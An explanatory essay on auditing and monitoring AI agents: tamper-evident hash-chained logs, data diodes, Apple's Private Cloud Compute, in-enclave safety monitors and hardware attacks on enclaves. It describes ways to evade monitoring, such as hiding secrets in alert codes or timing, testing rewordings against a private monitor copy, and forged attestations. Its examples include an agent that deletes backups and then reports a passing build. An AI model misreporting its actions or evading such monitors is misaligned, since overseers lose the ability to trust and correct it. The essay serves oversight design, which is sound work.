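Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had never looked at the ministry's content, because it doesn't do so in investigations of this kind. The reviewers used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These supported "elements" of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's consumption of storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith also credited the newspaper with having sources who knew things that Microsoft could not find out while keeping its privacy commitments.

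Business records can contradict a customer's story. If a government office says it uses the cloud for the documents of 500 employees, but its bill shows 10,000 terabytes of storage, it is storing 20 terabytes per person, far more than anyone's letters and spreadsheets would take up. The bill can't show whether the files are phone calls, satellite images or badly managed backups. To find that out, Microsoft needed to open the files or hear from somebody who had seen them.

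Smith wrote that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and was disabling specified subscriptions to make sure that the customer complied with its terms. He did not write that Microsoft had confirmed mass surveillance. A provider can act on evidence that falls short of proof because it is only deciding whether to serve a customer. Microsoft disabled services to the ministry based on evidence that did not include the files themselves.

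Microsoft took 50 days to get from the article to the announcement, and it might never have started without the article. Journalists and insiders are valuable, but a provider can't rely on them. Microsoft could also measure consumption and cut it off. Anthropic could do something similar with a self-hosted agent that calls its API, since it bills for the requests and can refuse them. On an air-gapped network, the supplier might know only how many servers it delivered and which faults the customer asked it to repair, and the developer of an open-weight model wouldn't have even that information.

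### A log that shows when someone has changed it

No provider is in a position to check, so the operator's log has to be credible to people who don't trust the operator. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, Anthropic keeps each Managed Agents session as an append-only log of model calls, tool calls and results. The software normally only adds entries, but a self-hosting customer runs the database, and a database administrator can usually change a row without going through that software. The same question applies to Google's air-gapped product, which Google advertises as having "immutable audit trails".

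A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and finding a second text with the same hash is meant to be infeasible.

In a chain, each entry includes the previous entry's hash, and its own hash covers both its text and that earlier hash. The table shows three entries from the bank's build-repair agent, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

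| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10, agent read the build log | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:14, agent deleted the backup folder | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 02:15, agent reported that the build had passed | b93a | 40d5 |

Suppose an administrator embarrassed about the backups removes entry 2. Entry 3 still contains b93a as the hash of the previous entry, but the entry now before it has the hash 7c1e, so anyone who checks the chain will see the break. If the administrator rewords entry 2 instead, its hash is no longer b93a, and the check fails at the same place.

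A more careful administrator would also repair entry 3 by changing its reference to 7c1e and calculating its new hash, perhaps e268. Calculating a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can do this. If thousands of entries follow, each needs a new hash too, but an ordinary computer could recalculate a month of them in minutes. The resulting chain would be valid but would no longer show that the agent touched the backups.

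Deleting entries from the end of the chain is even easier. If the administrator deletes entries 2 and 3, entry 1 remains a valid chain on its own because nothing in it refers to later entries.

Both tricks fail if someone else already holds the latest hash. Say the bank's auditor received 40d5 at three o'clock that morning. The shortened chain ends in 7c1e and the repaired one in e268, and neither contains an entry with the hash 40d5. The auditor can tell that the log has changed since three without having seen any of the entries.

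### Sending out 32 bytes an hour

A closed network has no obvious way to send the auditor that hash. An ordinary connection would carry it but would also give attackers a route in. A data diode carries data in only one direction, commonly over an optical fibre with a transmitter inside the network and a receiver outside. An attacker outside can't send commands through it, whatever software they control, because the hardware inside has no receiver. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* covers such one-way gateways among the tools for separating industrial control systems from other networks.

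The site needs to send very little. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so sending one an hour adds up to about 280 kilobytes a year. The receiver, which could be a regulator, an outside auditor or another department, records each hash with the time and keeps the list where the site's administrators can't reach it.

With hourly hashes, an administrator who edits the log at 02:40 can change the entries from 02:10 to 02:15 before the 03:00 hash goes out, and nobody will be able to tell. The same edit at 09:00 would be detectable because the log would no longer match the hash already sent. Sending a hash every minute narrows this gap and takes only about 46 kilobytes a day.

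A diode carries data only one way, so the site can't confirm that a hash arrived. It can send each hash several times, and the receiver can raise an alarm if none has arrived by five past the hour. The log should also get a routine entry every hour, even when no agent is working. Otherwise the hash stays the same through quiet periods, and the outsider can see when the site is busy.

The diode blocks entry but doesn't prevent leaks, and a 32-byte message is enough to leak an encryption key, since keys are often that long. A malicious program that controlled the link could send a key in place of a hash, and the receiver couldn't tell them apart because both look random. Inspectors would later find that the string matched nothing in the log, but the key would already have leaked. So the program that sends the hashes should run on a separate machine that agents can't write to.

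Some classified sites will refuse any outward electronic link for this reason. Operators whose main concern is secrecy more often point diodes inward, so that data can enter but not leave. Such a site can still print the hash once a day. It is 64 characters in hexadecimal, short enough for an officer to check by eye, sign and put in a safe at another office. The period in which someone could change the log undetected grows from an hour to a day, which may be acceptable if the main worry is a rewrite after a complaint arrives weeks later.

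### Deleting an entry without breaking the chain

An operator sometimes ought to delete an entry from a tamper-evident log, for example because it contains a patient's medical details. Deleting it breaks the chain linking the log's entries, just as deleting an entry to cover something up would.

The operator can avoid this by encrypting each entry's text with a different key before hashing it. The chain then covers the encrypted text, and the keys are stored separately. To delete the text of entry 2, the operator destroys key 2, so that nobody can read the text anymore. The encrypted text stays in place, so its hash is still b93a, entry 3 still matches, and an inspector can still check the whole chain.

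The order matters because no one could recalculate a hash of the readable text after the deletion. Such a hash might also reveal a short text, since someone who suspected that the entry read "patient is HIV positive" could hash that sentence and compare the two hashes.

A site that writes 50,000 entries a day needs only 1.6 megabytes of keys for them. A copy of key 2 in last week's backup would undo the deletion, so the site could keep the key store out of its normal backups and copy it to a second machine that deletes keys at the same time as the first.

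A dishonest operator can also destroy keys to hide evidence, since the chain still looks intact afterwards. The remedy is to log each destruction as a new entry, with the date, the reason and the people who approved it. The time and type of the original event can stay readable outside the encrypted part. An inspector who finds that the bank destroyed the key to "02:14, file deletion" two days after a customer complained would at least know what to ask about. Requiring two people to approve each destruction, and a week's delay, would make it harder to destroy evidence in a panic.

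### What a valid chain leaves out

A hash held outside the site shows that the log hasn't changed since the site sent it, but not that the log was accurate or complete. If an agent has a tool whose calls bypass the logger, the hash chain will still verify even though those calls are missing. A fault caused OpenAI's audit log to miss some changes to keys and users. That log could have passed a hash check every day, because the missing changes never reached it.

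An operator that wants to hide something can configure the logger to skip a certain project from tomorrow, even if it can't safely rewrite last month's entries. It can also run a second copy of the model on another machine without a logger. If the model is open-weight and the network is closed, nobody outside would have a billing record of that copy.

How much detail to record in each log entry is a separate choice. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) examines activity logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring, including how each would work when agents run on many operators' own machines. It describes versions of these measures that differ in how much they reveal and how intrusive they are. The same trade-off applies inside a closed site, where an entry that records only which document the agent opened won't show why the agent misunderstood it.

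A hash also does not show that anyone reviewed the agent's actions, and a logged approval does not prove it either. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval. But an entry that reads "approved, 14:02:07" records only a click, and if the same person approved eleven other requests in that minute, the log is better evidence of inattention than of review.

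### The work that reviewers have to do

An inspector has to visit the site, because outsiders can't send queries through the data diode. The inspector can bring the list of lodged hashes, recalculate the chain on a machine the site's administrators don't control, and check that every lodged hash appears in it at the right hour. A computer does most of this work, which establishes only that the log is worth reading.

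To test whether the log is complete, the inspector needs records from a different system. If the log lists 340 calls to the model on Tuesday and the machine that allocates the processors recorded 352, 12 calls are unaccounted for. The firewall's record of connections and the database's record of deletions can be used the same way, and it helps if different teams run these systems. The inspector can also visit unannounced, give the agent a task such as opening a marked file, and check whether the log includes it. Finding an unlogged second copy of the model is harder and requires an inventory of machines, and perhaps an inspection of the server room.

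Then people have to read some of the entries. At 20 minutes each, reading all the sessions at a site with 2,000 agent sessions a month would take about 670 hours, or four full-time jobs. Reading a random sample takes less time but misses more. If 20 of the 2,000 sessions broke a rule, a sample of 100 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 about 96%. Software can pick out further sessions that look suspicious, but the random sample should stay because it can include violations the software isn't designed to detect. The inspector should choose the sample after the site has lodged the hashes.

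Reviewers can test human supervision too. They might insert ten requests that plainly break the rules into a month of approvals, with safeguards so that approving them has no effect. If the staff approve eight of them, the operator learns more about its supervision than it would from thousands of recorded approvals.

None of this oversight works if the reviewers answer to the people they review. An internal audit team may be enough for a bank that wants to know what its agents have damaged. If the operator itself might be breaking the rules, as a surveillance unit might, the inspector has to come from outside it and have the authority to demand the keys.

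## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and monitoring inside protected hardware

Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024, handles requests to Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices, when they need a larger model than the device can run. Apple designed it so that its own staff can't read a request, even while a server is working on it. Someone who sends a request from an iPhone can't visit the server to test it, as an inspector could on a closed network, so Apple has the phone check the server.

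With Private Cloud Compute, Apple gave up most of the ways a provider can notice misuse. OpenAI and others are now exploring whether software inside the protected machine could restore some of that oversight by scanning everything while sending almost no information to people outside.

### A server with no way in for staff

Cloud companies can break a promise of privacy without meaning to. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives the example of an administrator who backs up a live server during an outage and copies users' data along with everything else.

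Apple left out the tools that make such accidents possible. A PCC server has no debugging mode, no general-purpose log, and no remote shell, which staff would normally use to log in from elsewhere and type commands. Only log entries and measurements that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave the machine. The server deletes a user's data after sending the answer. Any data that a bug leaves on the disk becomes unreadable at the next restart, because the server encrypts the disk with random keys that it doesn't keep.

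Apple also lists the hash of every software release in a public tamper-evident log, and its devices send data only to servers running software listed there. An insider who wanted to add secret logging would have to list the altered version publicly, or iPhones would not send data to the server.

Apple gives itself up to 90 days after listing a release in the log to publish the software, or less if an update is ready sooner. Until then, phones may trust software that outside researchers haven't been able to read. Nobody can remove a log entry unnoticed, so if Apple never published the software, outsiders would be able to tell. The risk to its reputation should deter Apple from abusing the delay, but it doesn't protect the requests people send before the software is published.

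### One request, from the phone to the server

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long email thread about a parent's illness, and the phone's own model isn't good enough.

The phone first requests a list of servers from PCC's load balancer, which spreads work among the machines. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The phone also presents a single-use credential, which proves that the phone is authorized but doesn't identify its owner. The load balancer returns a short list of servers that are probably available. Because the request doesn't reveal who the user is, the load balancer can't steer that user to a particular machine.

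The next step is remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement that lets an outsider check which software a machine is running. Each server calculates hashes of the software it loads as it starts up. Its security chip signs the statement containing these hashes with a private key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The server received a certificate for that key after Apple inspected the hardware. The phone checks the signature and the certificate, looks for the hashes in the public log, and rejects any server that fails a check.

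The phone encrypts the emails only after it has accepted the servers, and only those servers can decrypt them. The load balancer forwards the encrypted emails without reading them. One server decrypts them, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the emails.

Attestation can't show that the software it identifies is any good, so somebody has to read the code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the company's October 2024 release of tools for running the server software on a Mac, along with the source code of some components, including the filter that controls which log entries may leave a server. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. It also publishes quarterly audit reports on how it sets up PCC, and its list of them runs to April 2026.

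### What Apple can no longer find out

If one email summary in 50,000 came back blank, an engineer at most companies would open a few of the failed requests and might notice that each contained a table pasted from a spreadsheet. An Apple engineer would see only the number of failures and any other measurements Apple has approved. To find the cause, the engineer could try invented emails until one failed, or add a new measurement, which would require Apple to review, list and install a new release.

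Investigating abuse is harder still. The credential that hides who sent a request also hides whether two requests came from the same person. Even if Apple kept every prompt, it couldn't do the cross-request monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI want, because it couldn't group the prompts by sender. If someone used PCC to write scam messages to 300 pensioners, Apple would have no conversation to read when the victims complained and couldn't tell which user to block. Apple can still train the model to refuse such requests, or check each one inside the server.

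This loss matters little when the model summarises emails, but more when it acts for the user. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would take on new work, including complex reasoning and tool use by agents. The contents list of Apple's security guide, as copied by the document tracker ConductAtlas, now has an entry for an agent that keeps a persistent connection and "bounded cross-request state". In 2024, Apple promised that no user data would remain after a server returned its response. PCC may still meet the intent of that promise if the agent forgets everything when the connection closes, but "stateless" now describes it less exactly.

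### The move to Google's data centres

The new work runs on Google's cloud. Previously, PCC had run only on Apple's own chips in Apple's buildings. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the Google machines have Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and a Google security chip.

Apple therefore now depends partly on confidential computing, which processes data inside an enclave, a hardware-protected area designed to be unreadable to the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so Google's administrators should see only scrambled data even though they control the rest of the server.

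Apple added its own defences. It keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak user data, the attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in these protections over a summer preview, so the earliest users had fewer.

### A flaw in the logs

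PCC's few remaining logs were a weak point. A researcher at the security company Sentry (not the error-tracking service of the same name) found a flaw in the software that prepares a PCC server at start-up. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. An attacker who already had a privileged position on the network could have redirected a server's logs to their own machine. Apple has fixed the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

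According to Cyber Security News, the redirected logs recorded which app made each request, the type of work, the timing and the number of tokens, which roughly indicates the prompt's length. The logs contained no prompts, so a thief would have learned much less from them than from DeepSeek's open database.

The attestation would probably have missed the change because it covered the approved programs but not a settings file that determined where the logs went. The server would have looked normal to a phone. The researcher tested this only in Apple's research environment, not on live servers. Apple's openness helped, since the researcher found the flaw with tools that Apple had released.

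*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers this kind of gap perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail. An audit of WhatsApp's similar service also stressed it. A program can behave quite differently under different settings, so a hash of the program alone proves less than it seems to.

### A monitor that forgets what it reads

Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure for the company's models. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, Tetali disputes the idea that safety requires broad access to users' data, arguing that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without making human access routine. Tetali adds that customers could audit these guarantees, which they can't do with a written policy.

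For the bank in the earlier examples, a monitor built this way might work as follows.

1. The provider lists the monitor's hash in a public log. The hash covers its rules and settings as well as its program.
2. Before the bank's agent sends a prompt, its software checks by remote attestation that the server runs this monitor together with the model.
3. The server decrypts the prompt inside the enclave. The monitor reads it, along with the model's reply and any tool calls.
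4. If the monitor finds something suspicious, it picks a category and a severity from fixed lists. A small separate program confirms that the message contains nothing else and sends it to the provider.
5. The server erases the text, whether or not there was an alert.

Google already does part of this. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) describes a system that offers much the same service as PCC for Google's own features. Google says that its staff can't reach user data even in an emergency. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on an audit of the system by the security firm NCC Group, in which ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days. After the model has answered, software in another set of enclaves checks that the reply complies with Google's policies and contains no copyrighted text. Filtering inside protected hardware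 is therefore already practical, at least for one reply at a time.

Google's system requires users to trust the company more than Apple's does. An iPhone itself checks a server's attestation against a public log. In Google's first version, an internal Google service checked the servers, and the phone relied on the result. Anderson and colleagues concluded that a rogue administrator would have great difficulty reaching the data, but that Google could still extract it by acting "as a whole organization". They thought this was unavoidable because a company that designs the chips can always build in a way to copy what they process. Apple could do the same with its chips. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations in later releases.

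A monitor that retains nothing after each reply can screen requests only one at a time. To connect two requests made ten days apart, it has to store some data. It could keep a small set of counters for each account. A question about a software flaw would raise the "intrusion" counter to one, and a later question about hidden remote access would raise it to two and trigger an alert. Or it could keep encrypted records that only an approved version of the monitor can open, which is close to the commercial designs that store records with the customer. Counters expose far less, but nobody can apply a better classifier to them later.

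Both methods require the monitor to know which account sent a request. The bank identifies itself with its API key anyway, so it loses little. Apple would have to give up the anonymity that stops an attacker from singling out one person's requests.

Google is also moving away from systems that don't retain user data. In September 2026 it added persistent memory that works across a user's devices, according to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). If users accept a protected store that helps an assistant remember their plans, a similar store for safety records may be easier to propose, though users would benefit less from it.

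### How much an alert can reveal

OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*. If there were 16 categories and four severities, there would be 16 × 4 = 64 possible alerts, and each alert would convey log₂ 64 = 6 bits, less than one character of ordinary computer text.

One alert can carry at most six bits. An honest monitor would usually convey less, because some alerts are far more common than others. If nine in ten alerts were the same mild warning and the rest were spread evenly over the other 63 forms, the average would be about 1.1 bits per alert.

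A dishonest monitor could use the alerts as a code and send out a secret in pieces.

| Secret | Size in bits | Alerts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 | 3 |
| Random 16-character password | 105 | 18 |
| 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 43 |
| Page of 3,000 characters, uncompressed | 24,000 | 4,000 |

Limiting the number of alerts slows the leak. At 20 alerts a day, the page would take 200 days to leak, but the key would leak on the third day. An alert's timing can also carry information. If the monitor can send an alert at any second of an hour, its choice of second conveys up to log₂ 3,600, or 11.8 bits, nearly twice as much as the alert itself. The separate program in step 4 should therefore release alerts only at fixed times, even though this delays the most urgent ones.

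The number of bits also doesn't measure how much they matter. Suppose the provider, or a government that can compel it, adds a rule that raises a harmless-looking alert whenever a prompt mentions the bank's secret plan to buy a competitor. One alert then confirms the plan. Further rules could narrow down the price, and ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find any price up to $1,024 million to within $1 million.

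The hash in step 1 protects the bank against this if it covers the monitor's rules. Each new question then requires a new public entry, and a monitor whose rules change ten times in a week looks suspicious. If the provider can load rules from a file that the hash doesn't cover, the 6-bit limit gives the bank very little protection.

### Should the monitor's code be public?

Anyone can examine a published monitor for rules about takeover bids. Anyone can also download it and practise against it.

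Suppose the monitor catches 99% of the ways to phrase a forbidden request, and each rewording is an independent attempt. An attacker who tests rewordings on the live service will set off 99 alerts, on average, before one gets through, and the provider should have closed the account long before that. An attacker with a private copy of the monitor can test 500 rewordings on it, with a better than 99% chance of finding one that works. The attacker then sends only that one to the live service, so the provider sees no failed attempts.

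A provider could keep the detection rules secret but publish the program around the monitor, which limits the monitor's messages, holds them back and erases the text. The public log would still contain a hash of the rules, so customers would know when the rules changed. Auditors bound by confidentiality could read the rules. The public could verify how much the monitor can report but would have to trust the auditors about what it looks for.

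I expect most banks would accept that, since they rely on auditors for much else. It is less satisfactory for people who fear government surveillance, because the same government might be able to pressure the auditors.

Attestation also covers only the servers that produce it. Gloria Z points out that a machine's owner could start a second protected area without a monitor alongside the first, and neither area would have any information about the other. The bank is safe from this because its software refuses unlisted servers. But to confirm that a provider monitors every customer, a regulator would also have to account for all the provider's computing power, and Gloria Z knows of no settled way to do that.

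### Appeals, incidents and updates

Tetali names appeals, incidents, software updates and trust boundaries among the challenges of these designs.

The monitor has erased the conversation that would serve as evidence in an appeal. The bank can produce its own copy, but the provider can't tell whether the bank has removed the worst parts. The monitor could address this by giving the bank a signed hash of the text with each alert. The provider could then confirm that the bank's copy was the original, if the bank had kept one and chose to show it.

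The same gap appears after an incident. The monitor keeps no record of anything its rules missed, so nobody could search old transcripts the way Anthropic did to find its models' break-ins.

The faster an update is released, the less time there is to review it. If criminals start using a new technique on Monday, the provider will want a new rule in place by Tuesday, while the bank may want a week to review it. Apple's approach favours speed, since it can list a release at once and publish it later. This delay is easier to accept for a routine patch than for a change in what a monitor reports about customers.

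The trust boundary separates the protected machine from everything else, and agents constantly send data across it. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who runs an agent in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and verifies it perfectly, but because the agent uses Claude as its model, every prompt leaves the enclave and goes to Anthropic. The bank's agent might also search the web for an error message that includes a customer's name. The monitor could raise an alert about the search, but the search company would already have the name.

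### Attacks on the hardware itself

All these designs assume that the hardware keeps its keys secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with access to a server could extract the keys.

The TEE.fail attack uses a small device that sits between a memory chip and its slot and records the data passing through. The parts cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The cryptographer Schneier (2025) adds in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must have taken over the core of the server's operating system, and that the attack takes three minutes. TEE.fail works on the type of memory in current servers. Two similar attacks that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type, according to SecurityWeek.

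The researchers recovered encryption keys from the protected areas of Intel's and AMD's processors. In some cases they also recovered the keys that sign attestations, even from fully updated machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement about what a server is running. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, so someone could run a model with no protection.

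Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. The designers of this hardware mainly wanted to stop hostile software, and they relied on locks and cameras to prevent physical access. That is reasonable against remote attackers, but much less reassuring for a customer who wants protection from the data center's owner, which can enter the server room and controls the operating system.

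A false attestation could harm either side of a monitoring arrangement. A provider could copy the bank's prompts while assuring the bank that the monitor does not retain them. An operator with its own servers could switch the monitor off and assure a regulator that it was running.

The attack is relevant to the newer parts of both companies' systems, because Apple's servers at Google use Intel's technology and Google's Private AI Compute uses AMD's. Apple made its announcement more than seven months after the researchers published. Apple's extra defences make sense given the attack, because someone with a stolen Intel key would also have to get a machine past the second vendor's hardware and the ledger.

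Apple also limits what an attacker gains from a single machine. Suppose PCC had 2,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 20 of them. One compromised server could then read at most 1% of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose whose. A monitor that tracks business accounts removes the second of these protections, because each request has to identify its account. An attacker who controlled one server could wait for the bank's requests.

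### Counting misuse without reading conversations

A provider can also look only at totals instead of watching individual accounts. Anthropic took this approach with Clio, which it described in December 2024. Claude summarised each conversation without identifying details, and the system grouped similar summaries and dropped any group that was too small. Staff could browse the remaining groups without reading the conversations. Clio once revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they formed an obvious pattern.

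Clio protected users from Anthropic's analysts, but the conversations were still on Anthropic's servers. Google has since moved this kind of counting into protected hardware. According to Google, open-source software inside an enclave processes the individual records, and the company sees only anonymous statistics. Outsiders can verify the software.

A minimum group size doesn't always hide individuals. If a total rises from 50 accounts to 51 on the day the bank joins, anyone who sees both figures knows which group the bank is in. Differential privacy, which Google uses for some of these statistics, prevents this by adding a small random number to each total, so that the result doesn't reliably reveal whether any one account was counted. Each additional total about the same people weakens the protection slightly, so a provider that wants daily figures has to add more noise or accept less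 privacy.

Suppose the noise typically changes a total by about three. In an ordinary week, 40 accounts ask how to exploit a certain file-transfer program. If a lone attacker joins them, the provider can't distinguish the increase to 41 from noise. If criminals start a campaign and the total jumps to 640, the provider will notice, although some of the 640 may be administrators checking their own servers. The provider can't suspend anyone on this evidence, but it can write a new rule for the monitor that reads individual requests, which it might never have thought of without the total.

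Totals may be more useful for finding faults in the agents themselves. If agents delete files outside their assigned folder in two of every 10,000 runs, and an update raises that to nine, the total over a million runs goes from 200 to 900, and noise of three hardly matters. The provider can withdraw the update without reading any transcripts, but it cannot notify the operators of those 900 runs that their files are gone.
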